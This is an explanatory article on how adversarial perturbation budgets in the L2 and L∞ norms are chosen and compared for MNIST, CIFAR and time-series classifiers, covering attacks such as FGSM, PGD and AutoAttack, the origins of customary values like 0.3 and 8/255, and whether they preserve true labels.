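# Choosing perturbation budgets for adversarial tests on MNIST, CIFAR and time series, and converting them between the L2 and L∞ norms

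## What is a perturbation budget, and what do the L2 and L∞ norms each limit?

A perturbation budget is the limit on how far an attacker may change an input in an adversarial test. Without one, the attacker could simply replace a picture with a different picture. The attacker's aim is to produce an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a change no larger than the smallest step of an 8-bit image could alter the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers run such attacks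 to prepare for real adversaries, to estimate how badly a model can fail in the worst case, and to compare machine perception with human perception.

Much of the work on adversarial tests uses a few small benchmarks. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten and a hundred classes. Time-series benchmarks contain sequences such as heartbeat recordings or sensor readings. Papers usually state their budgets in either the L2 or the L∞ norm, and the numbers can differ widely. For example, RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant models, tests the same CIFAR images with a budget of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Readers need to know what each norm measures to judge whether a budget is sensible or whether two budgets match.

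### Inputs as vectors, and two ways to measure a change

A classifier receives its input as a list of d numbers. An MNIST image has d = 784 of them, one grey value per pixel. A CIFAR image has three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. For a time series, d is the length times the number of channels. Write the input as a vector x, and the perturbation as a vector δ with one entry for each input value; the model then sees x + δ. The two norms reduce δ to a single number:

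‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|

‖δ‖2 = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

An L∞ budget ε∞ allows every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε∞, so each input value can change by at most ε∞, and all of them can change by that much at once. An L2 budget ε2 limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can make small changes to many values or larger changes to a few. The L∞ budget allows any point in a cube around the input x, and the L2 budget allows any point in a ball around it.

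Carlini and colleagues treat the budget as one part of a threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The budget is based on the assumption that changes within it leave the input's true class the same, so a changed prediction must be an error. They acknowledge that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

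### How far apart the two norms can be

For any perturbation of d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The left inequality holds because ‖δ‖∞² is one of the terms in the sum and the other terms are not negative. The right one holds because each of the d terms is at most ‖δ‖∞². A perturbation that changes only one value makes the left one an equality, and a perturbation that changes every value by the same absolute amount makes the right one an equality. Two MNIST perturbations with the same L∞ norm can therefore differ in L2 norm by a factor of up to √784 = 28, and two CIFAR perturbations by a factor of up to √3,072 ≈ 55.4.

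Suppose an attacker changes n values in a CIFAR image by equal amounts, keeping every value within its scaled range of 0 to 1. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, each of those values can change by up to 0.5/√n. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, each can change by up to about 0.031, regardless of n.

| Values changed | Change to each, L2 budget 0.5 | Change to each, L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (127.5/255) | 8/255 |
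| 3 (one whole pixel) | 0.289 (73.6/255) | 8/255 |
| 254 | 0.031 (8/255) | 8/255 |
| 3,072 (the whole image) | 0.009 (2.3/255) | 8/255 |

The L2 budget is looser than the L∞ budget for changes to fewer than 254 values and tighter for changes to more, so neither set of permitted perturbations contains the other. Changing every value by the full L∞ budget produces a perturbation of L2 length 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 budget. If an attacker instead puts the whole L2 budget into one colour value, that value changes by 16 times the L∞ budget. Any rule for converting one budget into the other must pick a point between these extremes.

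### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is generally intractable (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020), so testers run an attack and measure the share of inputs on which it fails. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so this share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look better than it is. Certification methods prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, which gives a lower bound, often a very cautious one.

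The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error, but papers differ on which inputs to count. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before an attack and 450 correctly under it, giving a measured robust accuracy of 45%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides by all 1,000 images and counts the 100 that the model got wrong from the start as successes with a perturbation of zero, so the success rate is one minus the robust accuracy, or 55%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) divide by the 900 images that the model first classified correctly, so the rate is 450/900, or 50%.

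*RobustBlack* (2024) uses the success rate rather than robust accuracy because robust accuracy depends on both a model's resistance to attack and its ordinary accuracy, and models differ in both. But if a success rate is reported without its denominator, readers cannot convert it to robust accuracy unless the model makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

### The standard attacks

Most attacks start from the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer, and its gradient gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

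x + ε∞ · sign(gradient)

Every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε∞ in whichever direction raises the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this is the most damaging perturbation the budget permits. For a deep network it only approximates the most damaging perturbation, but in 2014 it made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images at ε∞ = 0.25.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) shows that, as long as the loss is close to linear, the L2 perturbation that raises the loss most points along the gradient, while the best L∞ perturbation follows only the gradient's signs. Suppose an input has two values and the gradient is (3, 4). With ε2 = 0.5, the best change is (0.3, 0.4), and the loss rises by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. With ε∞ = 0.5, it is (0.5, 0.5), and the loss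 rises by 3.5. In general, the loss rises by ε2 times the L2 norm of the gradient under an L2 budget, and by ε∞ times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries under an L∞ budget. An L2 attack therefore makes its largest changes to the values to which the model is most sensitive, whereas an L∞ attack can change every value by the full ε∞, because changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

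Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step with a smaller step size, usually from a random starting point within the budget. After each step it projects the result back into the budget. For L∞ it clips every entry of δ to between −ε∞ and ε∞, and for L2 it shortens δ to length ε2 if it is longer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the usual test. Its results show that measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack as well as the budget. The paper's CIFAR-10 network, trained to withstand attacks, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a single budget, it classified 56.1% correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so its true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 45.8%.

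AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein proposed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), after tracing many inflated robustness claims to badly chosen step sizes and a loss function whose gradient can vanish. The first two attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified input, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack cut the robust accuracy of 13 of them by over 10%.

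### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack as a whole are fixed-budget attacks: the tester sets ε, and the attack either finds an error within it or does not. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each input. Croce and Hein point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020) that one run of FAB gives the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. If the smallest perturbations for four correctly classified images have lengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.3 and 50% at a budget of 0.5. Plotting error or accuracy against the budget gives a robustness curve.

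A minimum-norm attack's search may miss the smallest adversarial perturbation, so the lengths it reports are at least as large as the true minimum, and the accuracy calculated from them is again an upper bound. Studies of these attacks also tend to report a mean or median length. Cinà and colleagues complain that these figures cannot be compared directly with a success rate at one budget.

AutoAttack tests whether a model can be fooled within one budget ε, but doesn't measure the smallest perturbation needed. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues therefore ran it at about ten budgets per model and joined the results into a curve of accuracy against ε. They measured the area by which AutoAttack lowered each model's curve, then compared it with the same measure for the combined best results of a large pool of minimum-norm attacks. On their 20 CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack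 reached at least 98.6% of the pool's figure in L∞ and at least 96.6% in L2. The attacks in the pool are also heuristics, so the true worst-case accuracy could be lower than either method found.

### Units

A perturbation budget is a number in the units of the input, and these units vary between papers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues report ε = 0.3 for MNIST on the 0-to-1 scale and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Dividing 8 by 255 gives 0.031, so the MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. L2 and L∞ budgets both change by the same factor of 255 between scales, so an L2 budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

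Many pipelines standardise inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation before passing them to the model. The subtraction doesn't affect δ, because δ is a difference between two inputs, but the division rescales it. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in pixel terms becomes 0.125 in standardised terms. An attacker who mistakenly applies ε∞ = 8/255 after standardisation is testing at only 2/255 in pixel terms. If each colour channel has its own standard deviation, a single ε in standardised units allows different changes to red, green and blue, so no single pixel budget is equivalent to it in either norm.

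Some early papers give ε on a scale other than 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but on a preprocessed version whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 was not a tenth of the pixel range. Their GoogLeNet example used ε = 0.007, which was one 8-bit step after that network's conversion of the pixel values, compared with 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Clipping

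Every entry of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 for the altered image to be valid. Values outside this range are usually clipped, meaning they are set to the nearest end of the range. For example, if an attack adds 0.031 to a pixel at 0.98, clipping sets the pixel to 1, so it changes by only 0.02. Rauber and Bethge point out in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) that whenever clipping changes a value, it makes the perturbation smaller, so an attack that scales δ to the L2 budget before clipping leaves part of that budget unused. Scaling δ up to compensate causes more clipping, so they derived an exact formula for the scaling factor that gives the desired L2 norm after clipping.

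Clipping can greatly reduce a perturbation's L2 norm on MNIST, because the pixels are close to binary, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe. It cancels any change that would lower a pixel at 0 or raise a pixel at 1. Suppose all 784 pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and a sign perturbation of size 0.3 pushes half of them out of range. The L∞ norm after clipping is still 0.3, because the other 392 pixels move by the full amount, but the L2 norm falls from 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 to 0.3 × √392 ≈ 5.9. The upper bound √d · ε∞ still holds for real images, but an attack that uses its whole L∞ budget may have an L2 norm well below it.

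## Which budgets are customary on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and where did they come from?

Most researchers who test a model on MNIST or CIFAR use one of a few customary budgets instead of working out their own. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They also looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large machine-learning conferences of 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at a single budget, so readers could not tell how those results would change at another. Five gave results at two or more budgets, and five across a wide range.

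Mądry and colleagues used the larger L∞ values, 0.3 and 8/255, in 2017. In the paper that introduced RobustBench, Croce and colleagues explain that it uses 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for both CIFAR datasets. Its rankings don't cover MNIST, which has no comparably established L2 budget. The table gives all values on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Typical use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
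| MNIST | L∞ | 0.1 | Models designed for proofs; attacks | Risse and colleagues |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | Attacks | Mądry and colleagues |
| MNIST | L2 | 0.3 | Comparing training methods | Risse and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 2/255 | Models designed for proofs; attacks | Risse and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 4/255 | Attacks | Risse and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | Attacks | Mądry and colleagues |
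| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.1 | Models designed for proofs; attacks | Risse and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | Attacks | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 8/255 | Attacks | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 0.5 | Attacks | Croce and colleagues |

Research on proofs of robustness often uses the smaller budgets. Several of the networks that Risse and colleagues tested came from a public collection for such research. These networks had been trained for L∞ budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, or for an L2 budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The values are probably small because proof methods are conservative and can certify few images at a large budget. The division isn't strict, since Risse and colleagues tested these networks with attacks.

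Some proof methods don't need a budget. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, which yields a certified radius for each input. Researchers can report the share of inputs certified at every radius. Three of the five papers that examined a wide range of budgets used this method.

### MNIST: from 0.25 to 0.3

The earliest work on adversarial examples in deep networks, by Szegedy and colleagues, minimised the size of the perturbation instead of setting a budget (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*).

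Goodfellow and colleagues introduced an L∞ limit in 2014 with an argument about precision. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier's answer should therefore not change when every input value changes by less than that, because the file could not have recorded the difference. The argument suits the L∞ norm, which limits each value separately. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) write in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that, to the best of their knowledge, the L∞ limit on adversarial examples originated with this argument. But the argument covers only changes below 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 8/255 is eight times as large, and a budget of 0.3 is about 77 times as large.

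In a footnote, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a different reason for their MNIST budget of 0.25. MNIST pixels are close to binary, so each one records little more than whether there is ink at that point. A budget of 0.25 lets a blank pixel rise to 0.25 and an inked pixel fall to 0.75, which leaves a clear gap between them. Goodfellow and colleagues also say that people can read the altered digits without difficulty, but they give no figures.

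This reasoning explains why an MNIST budget can be so much larger than a CIFAR budget, but it doesn't explain the choice of 0.25. At 0.3 the gap between blank and inked pixels is still 0.4, and it closes only at 0.5. Mądry and colleagues objected to an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

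The value 0.3 was in use before Mądry and colleagues adopted it. The March 2017 revision of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack on an MNIST classifier hosted by MetaMind. The attackers could see only the labels that the classifier returned, which they used to train a substitute network. They then ran FGSM on the substitute and submitted the altered images to MetaMind. At ε∞ = 0.3, the classifier got 84.24% of them wrong. With the same approach and budget, error rates reached 96.78% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 97.72% on one hosted by Google.

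*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* also comes closest to giving a reason for a value around 0.3, describing the changes at that size as too small to affect human recognition. It advises against going above 0.4, because larger perturbations fool few additional models and are easier for people to notice. The paper's test of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, also bears on the choice. The substitute-based attack at 0.3 succeeded on 38.54% of images when the network had trained on perturbations of 0.15, but on 1.31% when it had trained on perturbations of 0.3.

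Mądry and colleagues then trained and tested their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, without explaining why they chose that number. The network still classified 89.3% of test images correctly under their strongest attack. They released their code and invited other researchers to attack the network, but only attacks within the same budget counted.

Some evidence suggests that 0.3 was close to the largest budget their method could handle. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining the network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, failed at every budget above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable because such large changes are plainly visible, but that is a weak explanation, since a person can often read a digit through visible noise. The grey-square argument explains the failures above 0.5, but the failure at 0.4 may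 reflect the limits of that network and training method. Mądry and colleagues don't say whether they chose 0.3 because of such limits.

### CIFAR-10: how 8/255 became the standard

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, in the units of their preprocessed data, and caused an error rate of 87.15%. They didn't explain why they chose 0.1. Later work on CIFAR-10 measured budgets in steps of the 8-bit pixel scale, as had earlier work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

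Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM halved the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier even at the smallest budgets, and at the largest, the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people. They limited their remaining experiments to budgets of 16 or less, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. This reasoning supports an upper limit for ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR images, but it doesn't determine which budget to choose below 16.

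In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues reported results at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and 8 did not stand out. Under a single-step attack, their adversarially trained network classified between 73.5% and 74.5% of images correctly at all four budgets. Under one multi-step attack, its accuracy was 29.1% at 2, 7.5% at 4, 3.0% at 8 and 1.5% at 16.

Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained at one fixed budget resisted only perturbations of that size, so they drew a new budget for each training image from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 0 and 16. *PixelDefend* (2017) describes a similar procedure for CIFAR-10, also with a standard deviation of 8, and contrasts it with that of Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested at the same fixed value.

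Mądry and colleagues gave no reason for setting that fixed value at 8. They wrote it on the 0-to-255 scale and cited the ImageNet work, so they may well have taken it from there, but they didn't say so. They required in general that the permitted changes capture perceptual similarity between images. They described the L∞ limit as a natural notion that others had recently studied, and called for research on fuller measures of similarity.

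In 2018, Galloway and colleagues wrote that changes of up to ±8 per pixel value had become the setting of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They also reported growing concern that the L∞ threat model was unrealistically weak. On MNIST, other researchers had made the network of Mądry and colleagues perform worse than an undefended one with simple changes, such as rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack or flipping five pixels. Flipping a pixel from blank to ink changes it by about 1, so five flips have an L∞ norm of about 1 and an L2 norm of about √5 ≈ 2.2. Raising the L∞ budget to 1 would be a poor response, because it would also let the attacker erase the digit. The objection is therefore mainly to the choice of norm, and applies to 0.25 or 0.4 as much as to 0.3. Galloway and colleagues grant that a single L∞ figure makes comparison convenient when the field has few other standards.

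The values lasted partly because they are convenient in this way. Croce and colleagues note that researchers commonly test new L∞ attacks on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks published by Mądry and colleagues and on one other pair of models. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) states that it uses 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST so that its results are comparable with those of other published models. For MNIST it also uses the same number of PGD steps and the same step size as Mądry and colleagues. Comparability is a good reason to report a result at the customary budget, but it would be an equally good reason to use any other value that had become customary, such as 6/255.

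RobustBench strengthened the custom. Croce and colleagues chose its budgets to match those used to train the submitted models. Researchers who want to rank high now have an incentive to train at 8/255 or 0.5 too, and each model trained this way makes it harder for later researchers to change the budget.

### The L2 budget of 0.5

The origin of 0.5 is harder to trace. Croce and colleagues say they rely on values established in the literature, so 0.5 was already familiar on CIFAR by 2020, but they don't name the work that introduced it or give a reason for that particular value. They also don't derive it from 8/255 by a conversion rule. RobustBench uses the two budgets in separate tests.

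RobustBench has itself since become a source for the number. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, took both their L2 and L∞ budgets for CIFAR-10 from its website.

Other L2 budgets differ widely. On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues use 0.1, a fifth of the RobustBench value. On MNIST, they give 0.3 as an example of a typical budget, whereas Mądry and colleagues tested their network at budgets up to 4.5, fifteen times as large. The network remained fairly accurate at 4.5, but they remark that changes of that size could confuse even a person. An MNIST result described only as robust in L2 could therefore refer to an easy test or a very hard one.

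### Why CIFAR-100 uses the CIFAR-10 budgets

Croce and colleagues set the budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in a single sentence and give no separate reason for CIFAR-100. The likely reason is that the two datasets' images have the same format, so a given budget permits changes of the same size in both. Researchers can also reuse their attack code and network designs, and a change that is hard to see in a CIFAR-10 image should be about as hard to see in a CIFAR-100 image.

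CIFAR-100's classes, however, are less distinct than CIFAR-10's. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* points out that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have few classes, all highly distinct, whereas an attack on ImageNet may only cause a classifier to mistake one breed of sled dog for another. CIFAR-100 has some of the same problem, with separate classes for boys and men, and for oaks and maples. Robust accuracy counts mistaking one kind of tree for another as an error, just like mistaking a tree for a lorry, so the errors found at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 may be less serious on average than those on CIFAR-10. Similar classes may also be closer together in the L2 or L∞ norm, but confirming this requires measuring the distances between classes.

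### Do the papers justify the exact values?

Croce and colleagues give one general reason for the RobustBench budgets: researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same for every perturbation within the budget. Liang and colleagues reply that the same reason would support other values. They are right, because if no perturbation of up to 8/255 changes the true label, then none of up to 7/255 or 2/255 does either. The requirement can therefore rule out budgets that are too large, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining budgets to use.

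Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification of the usual budgets, found none, and suspect that the choices are purely empirical. Three years earlier, Risse and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had given reasons for the canonical values. This is slightly too strong, because Goodfellow and colleagues defended 0.25 on MNIST, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* set 0.4 as a ceiling, and Kurakin and colleagues explained why they stopped at 16 on ImageNet. These arguments support a range or a limit, but none of them leads to exactly 0.3, 8/255 or 0.5.

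A budget could also be justified empirically if models behaved differently above and below it. *Make Some Noise* (2022) reports CIFAR-10 accuracy at eight L∞ budgets, and its results give no sign of this at 8/255. The figures below are for a large network trained separately for each budget with ten-step PGD.

| L∞ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 81.2% |
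| 4/255 | 89.7% | 70.3% |
| 6/255 | 86.9% | 60.6% |
| 8/255 | 82.8% | 52.6% |
| 10/255 | 78.6% | 45.9% |
| 12/255 | 74.0% | 40.4% |
| 14/255 | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| 16/255 | 64.2% | 32.5% |

Accuracy under attack falls smoothly, by 10.8 percentage points over the first interval and 3.5 over the last, with no break near 8/255. A middling value may still be practical. At 2/255 the network resists most attacks, which leaves less room for a better defence to improve on it. At 16/255 it misclassifies more than a third of the unaltered images. At 8/255 it still classifies unaltered images fairly well and fails on about half of the attacked ones, so both better attacks and better defences can make a visible difference. This is a plausible advantage of 8/255, but 6/255 or 10/255 would have much the same advantage.

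### 0.031, 0.03 and 8/255

Some papers and programs round the budget of 8/255 (0.03137…) to 0.031, and Liang and colleagues give the RobustBench budget as 0.03. The rounding matters only if a program uses the rounded value as the actual limit, because the attacker can then change each pixel slightly less. A limit of 0.031 is 7.9 steps of the 8-bit scale, about 1% below the full budget, and 0.03 is 7.65 steps, about 4% below it.

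The difference is larger when the attacker must save the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file, because each value can then change only in whole steps of 1/255. A limit of 8/255 allows eight steps, while 0.031 and 0.03 allow only seven. A change of 7.9 steps rounds to eight, which slightly exceeds 0.031, so a program that checks saved images against that limit would reject a perturbation that is valid at 8/255.

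In *Make Some Noise*, accuracy under attack falls by about four percentage points for each 1/255 added to the budget between 6/255 and 8/255. At that rate, using a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255 would raise measured accuracy by about 0.4 points, and a limit of 0.03 would raise it by about 1.4 points. These are only rough estimates, because the paper's networks were trained separately for each budget, whereas a rounding error changes only the test. Still, the top two CIFAR-10 models in Croce and colleagues' printed ranking were only about 0.7 points apart.

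### A smaller budget for medical images

The customary values were still in use in 2026, including on images other than natural photographs. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether medical image classifiers rely on patterns that people can't interpret and small perturbations can reverse. Its five datasets included X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound images and tissue slides, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The study used an L∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 value, both to train resistant networks and to test them with AutoAttack. Under attack, the resistant networks achieved 57% to 74% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), while the ordinary networks fell to almost zero.

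Mouton and colleagues give no medical reason for the smaller budget. They describe 4/255 as common for image data and cite RobustBench, but RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR, whose images are the same size as the images in their study. To justify a budget on medical grounds, they would have to show how large a change could hide or imitate a sign of disease, and that might differ between an X-ray and a tissue slide.

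They checked whether the choice mattered by repeating their main comparison at 8/255, which they call common on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. The resistant networks became slightly less accurate on unaltered images. Networks trained only on the uninterpretable patterns gained a little accuracy on some datasets and lost more on others, but still did well above chance.

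## Do the customary budgets leave the true label unchanged?

Researchers justify the customary budgets by saying that no perturbation within them should change an image's true label. The budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 pass one check of this claim, which measures how close inputs of different classes are. But when people looked at images perturbed at the customary L∞ budgets, they gave a new label to about a fifth of the MNIST digits in one study. In another, they could not reliably recognise attacked versions of about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

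### Why close inputs force an error

The inter-class distance is the distance between two inputs of different classes in a stated norm. If two such inputs, x and x′, are a distance D apart in the L2 or L∞ norm, their midpoint, (x + x′)/2, is D/2 from each in that norm. If D ≤ 2ε, an attacker with budget ε can turn either input into the midpoint. The classifier gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the inputs, so no classifier can withstand every permitted perturbation of both.

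If all inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart, this obstacle disappears. A classifier could then give each perturbed input the label of the nearest original. This would always match the label of the input's own original, because the perturbed input is within ε of that original and more than ε from every original of another class. Perfect robust accuracy on these inputs is therefore possible, but this classifier has to know the originals in advance, and a network may not be able to learn to do as well from other examples.

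### How far apart the classes are

Risse and colleagues measured the smallest inter-class distances in six datasets, with all values scaled between 0 and 1. They first removed duplicates, since a picture that appears twice with different labels would make the smallest distance zero. Besides image datasets, they included HAR, which contains smartphone sensor data on six human activities, with 561 values per input.

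| Dataset | Norm | Smallest inter-class distance | Half of it | Customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | L2 | 3.03 | 1.52 | 0.3, but not settled |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 3.61 | 1.81 | 0.5 |
| HAR | L∞ | 0.26 | 0.13 | not given |
| HAR | L2 | 1.26 | 0.63 | not given |

On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 4.3 times the customary budget in L∞ and 3.6 times in L2. On MNIST, it is only about 1.5 times the customary budget in L∞. Papers use different L2 budgets for MNIST. A budget of 0.3 is far below half the smallest distance, but 4.5, the top of the range that Mądry and colleagues tested, exceeds even the full distance of 3.03, so an attacker with that budget could turn one of the two closest digits into the other.

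Risse and colleagues say that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness becomes unavoidable once the budget reaches the full inter-class distance. The midpoint argument shows that the trade-off starts at half that distance, which on CIFAR-10 is about 34/255 rather than 69/255. Just above that budget the trade-off is tiny, because a single close pair forces only one error. How quickly errors increase with the budget depends on the distances between the other pairs. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 0.27 to 0.70.

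The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures come from 10,000 images each. The full datasets are several times larger and could contain closer pairs, so the true minimums may be lower than those in the table, but not higher.

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) write in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* that any two MNIST digits are at least 3.24 apart in L2. That can't be true of a set that contains the pair Risse and colleagues found at 3.03. The two groups may have used different images or prepared them differently, but Wong and colleagues don't say which images they compared or how. The discrepancy is small, but it affects the L2 budget of 1.58 that Wong and colleagues used, which is just under half of 3.24 and just over half of 3.03.

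A budget shouldn't be reused on another dataset merely because the images have the same format. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in MNIST's format, but its smallest L∞ distance is 0.36, so MNIST's budget of 0.3 would force errors. A set of German traffic signs has CIFAR's format, and its smallest distances are 0.07 in L∞ and 0.90 in L2. CIFAR's L∞ budget of 8/255 would barely pass there, and its L2 budget of 0.5 would fail. Risse and colleagues didn't measure CIFAR-100, so we can't tell from their figures whether its more similar classes are far enough apart for the budgets it shares with CIFAR-10.

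### Why MNIST tolerates a larger L∞ budget

MNIST's L∞ budget is nearly ten times CIFAR-10's, and MNIST's near-binary pixels explain this better than the smallest distances do. MNIST's smallest L∞ distance is only about three times CIFAR-10's, and its smallest L2 distance is slightly smaller. Suppose a program sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 before classifying the image. If the original pixels were exactly 0 or 1, this thresholding removes any change smaller than 0.5, including every change within the budget of 0.3. Colour values in a CIFAR photograph can lie anywhere in the range, so a change of only 0.02 can move a value of 0.48 across the threshold. Thresholding would also destroy most of the picture.

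Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved a version of this for a simplified dataset. Every input value is −1 or 1, the two classes have opposite patterns, and random noise flips some of the values. If the noise isn't too strong, a linear classifier built from a single example will very probably misclassify at most 1% of unaltered inputs. With thresholding at 0, the same guarantee holds under any L∞ budget below 1, which corresponds to 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Without thresholding, a linear classifier needs many more examples to withstand an attack.

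Schmidt and colleagues then tried a similar idea on real images. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, one that ignored pixels within 0.1 of blank and one that ignored pixels within 0.1 of full ink. With this change alone and ordinary training, the network came close to the best published robustness at ε∞ = 0.1. Such filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that many successful MNIST defences work by learning to threshold.

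The near-binary pixels also account for the large L∞ distance between MNIST classes. Risse and colleagues observe that changing a digit into one of another class almost always means flipping at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white or the reverse. A single flipped pixel makes the L∞ distance close to 1, so the figure of 0.88 is a poor measure of how different two digits look. Thresholding can let a classifier withstand a budget of 0.3, but this doesn't show whether a person would still read the same digit.

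### Why distances between existing images are not enough

A perturbed image can lose its label without coming near any other image in the dataset. In a photograph of a grey bird in fog, the bird might differ from the fog by at most 16/255 in every colour value. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could then shift both to the value halfway between them, leaving only fog, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The distances between CIFAR-10 images can't rule this out, because they don't measure the contrast between an object and its background.

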